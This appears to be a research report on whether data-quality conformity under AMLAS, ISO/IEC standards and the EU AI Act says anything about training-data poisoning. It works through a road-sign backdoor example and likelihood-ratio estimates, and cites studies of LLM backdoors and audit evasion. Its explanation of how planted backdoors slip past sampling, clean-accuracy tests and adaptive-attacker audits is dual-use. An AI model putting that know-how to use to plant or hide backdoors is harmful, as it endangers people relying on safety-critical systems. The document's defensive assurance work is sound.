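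Clause 10.1 covers measures against data poisoning, and its five parts follow the five verbs in Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. CEN-CENELEC define "detect" as identifying an attack or attempted attack, and note that detection can rely on monitoring, the system's behaviour or characteristics of the data. For the sign detector, a developer might compare different contractors' labels for the same kind of sign. "Control" means limiting the consequences over time. For example, a car could be designed not to accelerate in response to a camera reading that disagrees with its map.

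Other clauses deal with identifying vulnerabilities and threats, determining the relevant risks, and documenting the measures and tests. Clause 11.4 covers poisoning resistance testing in less than a page, whereas the clause on adversarial testing has four subclauses, including one on how much the attacker knows. None of the 23 data-quality characteristics in ISO/IEC 5259-2 corresponds to clause 11.4, so a developer who has measured all of them has not yet done any of the poisoning resistance testing.

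Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC state that eliminating every cybersecurity risk is impossible and that the draft gives no guarantee against all attacks. Even full conformity would support only the claim that the provider took appropriate measures against poisoning, not that the data are free of it.

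The draft also makes the word "integrity" harder to interpret by taking its definition from ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary of information security, which defines it as the "property of accuracy and completeness". Those are two of the four data properties in AMLAS. A developer could show that the labels are accurate and the weather conditions complete, and then claim integrity as a cybersecurity standard defines it, with the sticker photographs still in the dataset. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took a broad view of cybersecurity that includes AI trustworthiness in its report on standards for the draft AI Act. Under that view, a folder named "cybersecurity" might contain only accuracy results.

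prEN 18282 is still a draft. According to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, it went to enquiry, the stage at which national members comment and vote, on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. The German listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry in Germany. Luxembourg's factsheet, Portail Qualité's *fiche technique ai act standards*, is recent enough to include the 2026 standard on quality management, and it still has prEN 18282 among the standards under development.

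The text of prEN 18282 may not change much before publication. CEN and CENELEC have adopted an accelerated procedure for AI standards, in which they skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive and leave the comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If they do this with prEN 18282, this summer's objections to clause 10.1 will have to wait for the second edition.

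### Are insiders "unauthorised third parties"?

Article 15(5) is about attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and CEN-CENELEC repeat the phrase when they describe the draft's aim. If the phrase excludes people with legitimate access, the clause that deals with poisoning does not cover the most plausible attacker in the running example, the contractor's employee, who has a login and whose job is to label images.

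"Third party" probably includes the contractor, since in Article 25 of the Act the term covers a company that supplies tools, services or components to the provider. The developer's own staff are harder to include, because on an ordinary reading an employee of the provider is not a third party to it.

"Unauthorised" could refer to the person or to the act. The employee has permission to label images but not to label them falsely. The draft's definitions favour the wider reading, which would include the employee, because an attack includes any attempt to "destroy, expose, alter, disable, steal" an asset, and the word "unauthorized" appears only beside access and use. The definition of data poisoning refers only to "the attacker". The sentence in Article 15(5) that names data poisoning covers attacks on the training data set and does not repeat the words "third parties".

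So the clause is better read as covering insiders, though the argument is stronger for a contractor's employees than for the developer's own. A provider who wanted to do less could still argue in good faith that it excludes insiders, and an assessor might accept that. A safety case that cites conformity with Article 15(5) should therefore state which attackers the provider considered, because a reviewer can't infer this from the clause.

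The usual defences against a dishonest employee are background checks, limits on who can edit which files, and logs of who changed what. Most of these belong to conventional cybersecurity, which CEN-CENELEC leave outside the draft's scope, along with data governance. Each team can then reasonably assume that another team is responsible for catching the employee. The data-quality team sees accurate boxes in its sample, the IT department sees a valid login, and the AI security team may be looking for outsiders.

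### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

Car makers handle attackers under ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), a standard on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles that complements ISO/PAS 8800. Its core is a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which the team lists the assets that need protection, works out how somebody could damage each one, and rates the harm (including harm to people) and the feasibility of the attack. If the team lists the training set as an asset, the analysis should turn up scenarios like the sticker photographs. But the standard covers vehicle electronics in general and is three years older than ISO/PAS 8800, so the team has to think of listing the training set without being prompted.

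EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published guidance on machine learning in 2024 with a similar division. One group of objectives covers data management, including accuracy, completeness, representativeness and origin. A separate objective on information security has the applicant identify security risks to the AI-based system and its datasets that could affect safety. One data requirement is protection against corruption during storage, processing and transmission. It could catch a change somebody made after the contractor delivered the images, but it would miss a label that was false on delivery. In late 2025 EASA proposed formal rules on AI trustworthiness. The Omnibus also includes a correction so that the Commission fully takes the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules.

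The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices covers the quality and representativeness of data under data management, and lists data poisoning as a threat under cybersecurity. The two topics overlap, because the list of threats also includes attackers who manipulate training data to introduce bias, and bias is normally a data-quality subject. If a skin-cancer detector performs badly on dark skin, the cause could be a gap in the data or tampering, and the draft gives the manufacturer grounds for checking both.

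An exception to this pattern is the *Data Safety Guidance*, which deals with malicious data in the same document as accuracy and completeness.

### One file or two?

If the rules put poisoning under security, a developer might reasonably leave it out of the safety case and cover it in a security file that other people write and review. Safety and security engineers argued about this division long before machine learning became common in vehicles.

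The arguments for separation are mostly practical. A safety engineer who is good at finding missing night scenes isn't necessarily good at imagining a clean-label attack, and a reviewer who doesn't know the attack literature may approve a weak argument because it looks complete. Regulators, customers and suppliers also read safety cases, so describing how the developer screens for poison, including the thresholds, would greatly help NIST's adaptive attacker, who plans around known defences. Attacks also change quickly, and developers don't want to reopen a whole safety argument for each new paper when a security team can update its own file.

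Safety engineers often use past data to estimate how frequently a component fails. This works badly for attacks such as planting a few hundred photographs in a training set, which have no failure rate because the attacker chooses when to act. The FDA's guidance on medical device cybersecurity recommends a security risk process, separate from the safety one, that assesses how exploitable a weakness is instead of how probable.

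The opposing view is called security-informed safety. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud argued for it in *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe* (2013). They start from an existing structured safety case and work out how security might affect it. The sign detector's safety case claims that it finds stop signs in 95% of frames. A car that drives through a junction because of a yellow sticker is as dangerous as one that does so because of fog. If the claim is about safety on real roads, failures with a hostile cause are still in scope.

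IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, gives this view some official support. It requires users to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis, and recommends a security threat analysis where a security threat is reasonably foreseeable. It leaves security measures to other documents, so the safety team can hand that work to others but still has to find out whether the threat exists.

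Poisoning can damage the evidence as well as the product, which is another reason against full separation. If the same contractor labels the verification images, the employee can falsify those labels too, making the 95% figure unreliable. The safety argument depends on nobody having done this, even if this assumption is unstated.

The practical arguments justify a separate document, but not leaving poisoning out of the safety case. The safety case can include a claim about poisoning and cite the security file for support, giving the file's version, the attackers it covers and the remaining risk, but not the thresholds. prEN 18282 fits this arrangement, since CEN-CENELEC intend its methods to feed into the provider's overall risk management and not to form a separate system. The pace of change is a reason for care, because a safety case that cites last year's security file may rest on a conclusion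 the security team has since withdrawn.

Who may accept the risk remains in dispute. A security team might accept it on commercial grounds, judging that a dishonest annotator is unlikely and expensive to guard against. On the security-informed view, that decision belongs in the safety case because the people at the junction bear the consequences. If the security file is confidential and the safety case only refers to it, the safety reviewer may never learn of the decision.

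## How does data-quality conformity come to stand in for evidence about poisoning?

The rules mostly keep data quality and security apart, so taking a quality result as an answer about poisoning is a mistake. It is an easy one to make, and it doesn't require anyone to write anything false. Suppose the sign detector's developer has checked the training data against DR1 to DR5, and every check has passed with the sticker photographs still in the set. The developer's report states that the data meet five requirements. By the time somebody approves the car, that specific claim may have become a general belief that the data are fine.

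*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) lists fallacies drawn from general works on logic and from real safety arguments, for reviewers who have no training in logic. The list includes equivocation, which means using one word in two senses, and the omission of key evidence, both of which can occur in a data argument.

### A broad claim on narrow support

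The top claim of the AMLAS data argument, that the data are "sufficient", rests on narrower claims about relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Those narrower claims show exactly what the developer checked, but a reader who sees only the top claim cannot tell from it that "sufficient" covers just those four properties.

Most readers of a large safety case probably see only the top of each branch. The argument for the whole car cites the data argument as one of many supports but leaves out the four narrow claims. A summary for the approval authority then cites the argument for the whole car.

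The argument needs a reason why the four properties are together sufficient. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety-argument templates at the consultancy Adelard for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), call such a reason a side claim, which justifies the step from the lower claims to the one above. They admit that they often leave side claims out of their outlines "for conciseness", and add that a real application would need them. For the sign detector, the side claim would be something like "data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced are sufficient for a safe detector". Unless the safety case states this claim, a security engineer has nothing explicit to object to and nobody has to defend it.

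The diagram attaches the data requirements as context, so "sufficient" has a definition here, and a reviewer who applies it makes no error. But under that definition, the claim is too narrow to support the conclusion, higher in the argument, that the detector is safe on real roads.

Confirmation bias is a further pressure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She thought analysts would do better to try to show that it is unsafe. An argument pattern with four blanks for favourable results does little to counter this bias, because a team can fill them all without searching for poisoned examples, such as a stop sign with a sticker and a false label.

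### One word, several meanings

A single document can use "integrity" in both senses. Abbaspour and colleagues begin their paper on driving datasets with the statement that "Dataset integrity is fundamental to the safety and reliability of AI systems". Their verification step checks data integrity with automated tools that examine format and statistics. Their advice on compressing image files aims to save storage without harming the "integrity and utility of data", where the word concerns loss of detail. In the conclusion they recommend access control, encryption and threat modelling, and expect these to improve the "integrity and trustworthiness" of driving systems, which is the security sense or close to it.

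All of these uses are normal English, but a safety engineer could mistakenly take the first sentence as the claim and the verification result as its evidence. The safety case would then use a tool's finding of no missing fields to support a statement that many readers understand to cover tampering. Abbaspour and colleagues don't take this step, since they leave attacks and unauthorised changes to future research. An engineer who copied the first sentence and the verification step, but not the conclusion, would equivocate without knowing it.

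### Poisoning in the preamble

A standard can also mention poisoning and then offer measures for something else. The published introduction to ISO/IEC 5259-2 does not mention poisoning, but ISO/IEC's purpose statement for it does, as reproduced by the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of AI standards. The statement cites the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24028 as addressing data-quality challenges that include "data poisoning, and adversarial attacks". The next sentence begins "Organizations can use this document to select and implement the data quality measures", meaning measures that meet their own requirements.

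ISO/IEC describe what a different report covers, and then offer measures for whatever the organisation requires. They do not claim that the measures deal with the challenges just listed, though someone who reads the two sentences together could conclude that. The statement's copyright line is dated 2022, two years before publication, so the committee may have dropped the reference to poisoning while revising the text.

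An engineer choosing standards for a project may well start from a catalogue page, because the standards cost money. The engineer could then easily write a line in the safety case such as "data challenges, including poisoning: see conformity with ISO/IEC 5259-2". A reviewer who checks the same page will find the word "poisoning" on it.

### Tables that match one list to another

Safety teams often use tables to show that one set of requirements covers another. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, built one from DO-178C, the main software safety document for aircraft. They reasoned that training data in machine learning take the place of the detailed requirements from which a programmer would write code, so DO-178C's checks on those requirements should have counterparts for data. They took seven checks, including accuracy, consistency and traceability,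 and derived nine areas in which engineers need confidence in the data. The table marks which areas correspond to which checks.

Each of the seven checks has at least one cross in the grid. Banks and Ashmore infer that the nine areas are necessary and rightly warn that they may not be sufficient. The grid can show that an aircraft-software check has no counterpart for data, but not that the original list missed a threat, and none of the seven checks concerns an attacker.

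DO-178C also leaves most of its own reasoning unstated. In *Explicate '78* (2015), Michael Holloway of NASA set out to reconstruct its implicit assurance argument. A table copies a standard's requirements without the argument behind them, so any limits on that argument, such as a concern with developers' mistakes and not with sabotage, are easy to lose.

Banks and Ashmore place poisoning under the fourth of their nine areas, that the data are "syntactically and semantically correct", and recommend tests for it there. But they also write that data from real systems should be correct in this sense if the team records them through a formally structured process under strong configuration control. A reader who stopped at that sentence could mark the area as done because of good record-keeping, without testing for poisoning, even though the employee's photographs would pass through the same well-run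 process as all the others.

Their next step comes closer to the misreading than anything else in the works this section covers. They suggest guidance on managing safety-related data, naming the 2018 edition of the *Data Safety Guidance*, for help in "minimizing the potential for data poisoning". This is defensible, because good data management does reduce the opportunities for tampering. They add that tools for detecting poisoned data may allow a stronger argument. Someone who quoted only the reference to the guidance would have a published source for treating data management as evidence about poisoning.

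Their example also shows how poisoned data could pass for noise. A fictional drone has to classify whether it is in the air, approaching, landing or landed, using accelerometer, altimeter and airspeed readings. A very smooth landing in wet conditions can produce readings much like those from flight, so an unpoisoned dataset may contain records that seem to contradict each other. An engineer who found a few false labels could therefore explain them without suspecting an attack.

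A table in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) can turn a security measure into evidence of data quality. It lists 18 methods for the data stage, adapted from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), the survey on which AMLAS draws. One of them, "Use trusted data sources, with data-transit integrity guarantees", is about the closest the table comes to a defence against tampering. But the table's columns for what a method supports are relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. A team that vetted its suppliers would have to enter the result under one of those four, and a later reader could not tell whether anybody had considered a hostile supplier.

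### A presumption, or a pass mark, read as a fact

A presumption of conformity, such as the one in Article 42(1) of the AI Act, is a legal rule, whereas evidence in a safety case must give a reason to believe a claim. "Presumed to meet Article 10(4)" therefore belongs in a compliance file but is poor evidence for the claim that "the data are sufficient". The wording can change gradually, though, from "presumed to conform" in the legal department's text, to "conforms" in the project's compliance spreadsheet, to "conformity of the data established" in the safety case.

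A real check can mislead in the same way if the reader forgets what the requirement was. ISO/PAS 8800, as Abbaspour and colleagues quote it, defines verification as confirmation through objective evidence that "specified requirements have been fulfilled". In their example, a dataset must have at least 10,000 annotated images. Suppose a team has 9,999 and the contractor's employee supplies one more, with a planted trigger and a false annotation. The test now correctly passes the dataset because of the poisoned image, and the verification record is accurate.

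According to Habli and colleagues, the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as part of a move away from compliance-based regulation. Regulators would set goals, and the people who built and ran the plant would argue that they had met them. If a safety case rests entirely on compliance records, such as data-quality conformity results, it has the form of such an argument, but the developer has shown only compliance.

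### Two teams, neither of which looked

Safety and security assessors can each believe that the other has dealt with the training data. AMLAS could allow this because its patterns have one assumption node, which states that the system safety process has identified the safety requirements allocated to the machine-learning component, and the data team relies on that assumption. If the system safety process considered only accidents because it expected the security department to handle attackers, the data team never receives a requirement about planted data. The team then correctly reports that the data meet every requirement it received. The security department sees that the training data have their own assurance stage and validation report, and may leave them off its list of assets to protect.

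Something similar happened in a British military safety case, though no attacker was involved. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers. BAE Systems, which prepared it, had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading the reports. The Ministry of Defence project team could point to the contractor and the adviser, and each of them could point to someone else.

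Habli and colleagues cite the Nimrod review when they warn that a safety case can become a "paper-based bureaucratic exercise". The Nimrod hazards were at least all safety hazards, which everyone involved was competent to assess. With poisoned data, each team has a good professional reason to think the other is responsible for the question.

### How published arguments treat poisoning

If quality evidence often stood in for evidence about poisoning, published safety arguments might show signs of it. Paterson and colleagues work through the AMLAS sign detector in detail but don't mention poisoning. They consider dangerous outcomes that a backdoor could produce, such as a detector confusing one sign with another, but discuss only non-malicious causes. They also don't record freedom from poisoning as an assumption that a reviewer could challenge.

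The example also leaves a route for poisoning that no check on the images could rule out. To save training time, the team starts from a network that another company might well have trained, taken from the perception system of an autonomous truck. The reason given in the development log is that driving scenes are similar, so the truck's learned weights should be close to what the car needs. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it doesn't establish who trained the truck's network or on what data. Poisoned pre-trained components are one of the attacks in Article 15(5), but the four data claims apply only to the sign detector's own data.

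Paterson and colleagues report that other teams have since applied AMLAS elsewhere. Borg and colleagues used it for SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and Hawkins and colleagues used it for a satellite that raises wildfire alerts. The wildfire argument centres on two hazards, missed fires and false alarms, and a backdoor could cause either. The AMLAS data pattern contains no claim about poisoning, so teams that want one have to add it, whatever the application.

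Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, also work with traffic signs, but on test data. Their tool, pyAC, lets data scientists build part of an assurance case in the Python notebooks they already use. The worked example supports a claim that risk from bad test data is as low as reasonably practicable, a common criterion in safety engineering. A technique called confident learning flags labels that are probably wrong, and a person checks them and corrects any errors. They don't mention poisoning. The procedure might catch an image of a stop sign labelled "speed limit", but only as an error to correct. If a team corrected forty such labels one at a time without asking why they all involved stickers, it would remove the evidence of an attack while improving the dataset.

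The Adelard templates do name the threat. Bloomfield and colleagues list four doubts about whether a dataset is adequate:

- the validation data do not match the application
- biases in the data remain unaddressed
- somebody has poisoned the datasets
- irrelevant features dominate the algorithm

A few pages later, a table summarises the doubts about the machine-learning sensor, with possible mitigations for each. None of its 18 rows is for poisoning. Bias has no row of its own either, so this looks more like an editing slip than a decision that poisoning doesn't matter, but a busy team will probably work from the table. The nearest row is "Data has not been validated", and its mitigations are more validation checks, more diverse data and guidance for annotators. A team that put poisoning there would be responding to it with quality checks. Bloomfield and colleagues do consider attackers elsewhere,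 such as one whose inputs push the system's confidence scores out of range and force it into a degraded mode.

*The BIG Argument* covers both narrow and general-purpose models. For narrow models, Habli and colleagues reuse the four-property AMLAS data argument, which does not mention poisoning. They mention data poisoning once, in a footnote about people who might use a general-purpose model to develop biological threats. They close by calling for closer integration between safety and security assurance.

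The arguments for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, rely mainly on tests of the model rather than checks of the dataset. Habli and colleagues redraw a structure by Clymer and co-workers, whose top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each capability, the developer argues that the model can't cause such an outcome, or that controls reduce the risk. As an example of the evidence, Habli and colleagues cite the joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the British and American AI safety institutes, which covered biology, cyber capabilities, software development and the strength of the safeguards, but not poisoning. Data-quality conformity therefore doesn't stand in for evidence about poisoning in these arguments. They have a related weakness, though, because a model with a backdoor could do well on every test that lacks the trigger.

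| Published argument | Evidence about the data | Treatment of poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Paterson and colleagues, road-sign detector | Validation results for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | Not mentioned |
| Jöckel and colleagues, traffic-sign test data | Detection and correction of wrong labels | Not mentioned |
| Banks and Ashmore, drone landing detector | Nine areas of confidence in training data | Tests recommended; data-management guidance suggested, with detection tools as the stronger option |
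| Bloomfield and colleagues, camera-based sensor | Amount, diversity, validation and features of the data | Listed as a doubt, but missing from the table of mitigations for the sensor |
| Abbaspour and colleagues, driving datasets | Nine dataset properties and four methods of safety analysis | Security against attacks left to future research |
| Habli and colleagues, narrow and general-purpose models | The four AMLAS properties for narrow models; mainly model testing for general-purpose ones | One footnote, about misuse |

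### How far the misreading is documented

None of the six data arguments in the table makes a detailed case that nobody has poisoned the data, and none refers the question to a specific security file. But none claims that the data are free of poisoning because they passed a quality check, which counts somewhat against the worry that such checks stand in for evidence about poisoning. Only Banks and Ashmore come close, when they argue from data-management guidance to a lower risk of poisoning, and they qualify that step in the next sentence.

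The broad parent claim, the shifting sense of "integrity", the purpose statement and the tables all appear in the published works. A hurried reader could easily conclude from them that conformity to data-quality requirements is evidence against poisoning, but this is an inference from how the arguments fit together. None of these works describes an actual case, such as a certification reviewer accepting quality results as an answer about planted data.

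Published papers are also a poor place to look for an example of this misreading. All six are templates, methods or illustrations by researchers who know the field and have no deadline for putting a product on the road. The misreading is more likely in companies' own files, which they rarely publish. Habli and colleagues call urgently for case studies of safety cases for actual AI systems. Six papers are too few to estimate how common the misreading is, and they leave out poisoning partly because of their scope.

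Whether reviewers would catch the error is just as uncertain. Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in real safety arguments, but that doesn't show how many a typical reviewer misses. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers safety cases with this fault planted in them and counting how many notice it, but none of the works in the table does this. Evidence on safety cases in general is thin too. Habli and colleagues report the critics' complaint that little robust evidence shows safety cases are an effective way to regulate, and concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible. A regulator therefore has no measured basis for assuming either that review will catch the mistake or that it will miss it.

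## How much does a passed data-quality check say about poisoning?

A safety reviewer may reasonably worry a little less about poisoning when the training data passes every quality check, even if nobody has claimed that the checks cover poisoning. To judge how much less, the reviewer has to compare how often a poisoned dataset would pass the checks with how often a clean one would.

### The likelihood ratio

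For a passed check, the likelihood ratio *L* is

*L* = P(pass | poisoned) / P(pass | clean)

*L* is the probability that a poisoned dataset passes the check divided by the probability that a clean one does. If *L* is 1, poisoned and clean datasets pass equally often, so a pass is no evidence either way. If *L* is 0.1, a poisoned dataset passes a tenth as often as a clean one, so a pass is fairly good evidence that the data are clean.

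Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest when written with odds. If the probability of poisoning is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

odds after the pass = *L* × odds before the pass

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 1% probability (odds of 1 to 99) that somebody has poisoned the data. To lower that to 0.1%, the reviewer needs a check with an *L* of about 0.1, meaning it stops about nine in ten poisoned datasets.

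The 1% is a placeholder, since nobody has reliable figures for how often attackers poison the data of safety-related systems. *L* does not depend on this starting probability, so two engineers who disagree about how likely an attack is can still agree on how much a passed check should shift their odds. *L* varies with the kind of poison, though. The same check can have a low ratio for bulk label swaps and a ratio of exactly 1 for a clean-label attack, so the ratio means little unless the developer names the attack.

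### A sample of 1,000 images from a million

In an illustrative example, a training set holds 1,000,000 images, 250 of them planted. Each planted image shows a stop sign with a yellow sticker and is labeled "speed limit". An inspector looks at 1,000 images chosen at random.

Each planted image has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance that all 250 are left out is about 0.999²⁵⁰, or 0.78, so the sample includes at least one planted image about 22% of the time.

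The inspector also has to recognise a sampled image as planted. Most inspectors are looking for badly drawn boxes and have hundreds of images to check, so suppose they recognise one planted image in ten. Each planted image then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being both sampled and recognised. The chance that all 250 escape is 0.9999²⁵⁰, or about 0.975, so the inspection catches the poisoned set about 2.5% of the time.

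If a clean set always passes, *L* is 0.975. A pass then lowers the odds of poisoning from 1:99 to about 1:101.5, and the probability from 1% to about 0.98%, so it should barely change how worried a reviewer is.

A larger sample helps only if it is much larger. The inspector needs about 12,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one planted image. If the inspector recognises one in ten of the planted images they see, they need about 120,000 for a 95% chance of recognising at least one.

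Dataset size also matters. In the table, only the size changes, while the number of planted images stays at 250 and the sample at 1,000.

| Images in the set | Chance that the sample includes a planted image | Chance that the inspector recognises one | *L* for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 92% | 22% | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 22% | 2.5% | 0.975 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.998 |

A developer who collects ten times more data and keeps the same inspection therefore loses most of what little the inspection was worth.

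These figures overstate how well the check detects poisoning, because they assume that each planted image gives the inspector a separate one-in-ten chance of recognizing the poison. Recognition probably depends instead on whether the inspector has ever thought about stickers. If one inspector in ten has, and the others never notice, then looking at 120,000 images catches the poison about 10% of the time instead of 95%.

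The figures also assume that recognising one planted image is enough to reject the dataset. It usually isn't, because even the stricter accuracy check, in which a second person relabels the sample, allows some disagreements. If 2% of the labels are wrong by accident and the check allows up to 30 disagreements in 1,000, a clean set passes about 98.7% of the time. The planted images add a quarter of an error to the sample on average, so the poisoned set passes about 98.5% of the time even if the second person disagrees with every planted label, and *L* is 0.998.

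A failed inspection would be much stronger evidence of poisoning than a passed one would be against it. If the inspector found a mislabeled stop sign with a sticker on it, then searched for others like it and found a handful, it would be hard to blame carelessness.

### DR1 to DR5 on the planted set

Each of the five data requirements in Paterson and colleagues' worked example can have its own ratio. The table gives rough values for the same planted set and, unless noted, the same assumptions about recognition.

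| Requirement | What the team would report on the planted set | *L* for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images representative of the vehicle's camera | Comparable camera, identical resolution | 1 |
| DR2: only signs found on UK roads | German signs removed | 1 if the team filters by label; about 0.78 if people look at every image and would notice one planted image in 1,000 |
| DR3: boxes contain the whole sign | Boxes accurate in the sample | 1 for the boxes alone; about 0.975 if the inspector also questions labels |
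| DR4: equal numbers of each sign | Classes equal after merging and trimming | 1 |
| DR5: every viable combination of conditions present | All combinations present, some with synthetic images | Slightly above 1 |

DR1 and DR4 have a ratio of 1 because the team can check them by comparing two cameras and counting images, without opening any individual picture.

The evidence for DR3 also includes training for the labelling staff. Training reduces accidental errors, but it doesn't stop an employee from deliberately mislabelling data, and it teaches that employee what an acceptable box looks like.

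If the planted photographs happen to fill a gap in the coverage of damaged or partly hidden signs, a poisoned set is a little more likely to pass DR5 than a clean one. A pass then slightly raises the probability that the set is poisoned. The effect is too small to act on, but it rules out DR5 as evidence against this kind of poisoning.

DR2 can have the lowest ratio of the five, but only if people rather than a script looked for the German signs. The validation report may omit that detail.

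Multiplying the five ratios together would be a mistake, because that is valid only if the checks pass or fail independently of each other given whether the data are poisoned. These checks share the same images and metadata, and often the same staff.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Safety engineers know how to handle a small rate of wrong labels. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) give the example of a recogniser that is allowed to miss a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. They calculate that it must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 stop-sign test images to meet this target with 99.99% confidence.

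That calculation assumes that every label in the test set is correct. To drop the assumption, they estimate the rate of wrong labels, for instance from how often several annotators agree, and add it to the failure rate. If 0.1% of labels are assumed to be wrong, the limit falls from 149 misses to 64. They deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that every wrong label hides a real failure.

This is a careful method for accidental errors. The 250 planted images in a million are 0.025% of the data, a quarter of the label-error rate in their example, so the poison would fall well within the allowance if an engineer applied it to training data. But accidental errors are spread over many signs and kinds of mistake and mostly push the model in different directions, while the planted images all train it to do the same thing.

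The share of planted images in the dataset also does not indicate how often cars will encounter the trigger. The attacker can put the sticker on a stop sign at one busy junction, and every car with the detector that drives through will pass it.

An attacker who learns that the acceptance limit is 30 disagreements in 1,000 can work out how many false labels will pass the check, whereas accidental errors don't change when the developer publishes the limit.

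*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tests audits of training labels against backdoors in which the attacker changes only labels. Some audits find a good share of the false labels when the attacker does not adapt to them. When the attacker knows which audit is running, the ranking of the audits reverses, so a developer who picked the best performer from a published comparison could end up with one of the worst. Better detection also did not reliably produce a model less affected by the backdoor. In one comparison, two audits removed the same number of samples and scored 0.727 and 0.673 for finding the poisons, but the model trained after the higher-scoring audit was slightly more affected by the backdoor (25.7 against 23.0).

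Developers sometimes check data against a small reference set that they trust, which works only if the reference set is clean. According to *SAGE* (2026), earlier researchers tested five defences of this type and found that performance collapsed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. For one detector, a single poisoned image among 100 made it worse than guessing. If the labelling contractor also supplies the reference images, the employee may need to get only one poisoned image into the set.

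### Why accuracy on clean test data stays high

Testing the trained model would often reveal the damage from indiscriminate poisoning, but it is less likely to reveal a backdoor. Cinà and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks assume the model is flexible enough to learn both the ordinary task and the attacker's task. Modern image networks usually are, and the two tasks conflict only when the trigger is present.

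Researchers therefore measure accuracy and attack success rate separately. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers calculate accuracy on clean test samples. For the attack success rate, they add the trigger to test samples from outside the attacker's target class and measure the fraction that the model then assigns to that class. A model can score 95% on both, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can calculate only the accuracy.

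Paterson and colleagues require the detector to score at least 0.90 on stop signs in mean average precision, which combines how well it finds, classifies and locates signs. It must keep that score across the weather, lighting and damage levels DR5 covers. The trigger would appear in the tests only if a tester regarded a yellow sticker as a form of damage and then thought of adding one.

Planted images that get into the test data can make the test favour a backdoored model over a sound one. Suppose the developer sets aside a random tenth of the million images for testing. About 25 of the planted images would be among them, with their false labels. A backdoored model answers "speed limit" for these, which matches the label and counts as correct, while a sound model answers "stop" and is marked wrong. This is the worst case that Kläs and colleagues assume, in which a wrong label hides a real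 failure. AMLAS requires the team that collects the verification data to be independent of the model's developers, which would help if it also meant using a different labelling contractor.

### Constant numbers in growing datasets

The number 250 in the example comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of a language model's training data or a fixed number of documents. Earlier researchers had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an impractically large amount of text.

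They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Larger models got more clean text, as is normal, while the number of poisoned documents stayed at 100, 250 or 500. The planted behaviour was producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured it by the rise in perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

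The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by over 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, where an existing model is trained further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed.

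In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues backdoored a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it switched from English to German after a trigger, and then ran eight standard benchmarks. The largest change was a drop of one percentage point, on a test of logical reasoning. When they reran that test on the unpoisoned model, its score differed from the published result by 1.5 points. So the benchmark scores could not distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one, and *L* for a good score is about 1.

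Most data-quality criteria are shares, such as 97% of labels correct or less than 0.1% of documents corrupted. If an attacker needs the same number of poisoned items however large the dataset is, the poisoned share eventually falls below any fixed limit as the dataset grows. Sampling also takes more work as the dataset grows. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned items, an inspector must look at about 1.2% of the dataset, whatever its size. That is 12,000 images in a set of a million, and 12 million in a set of a billion.

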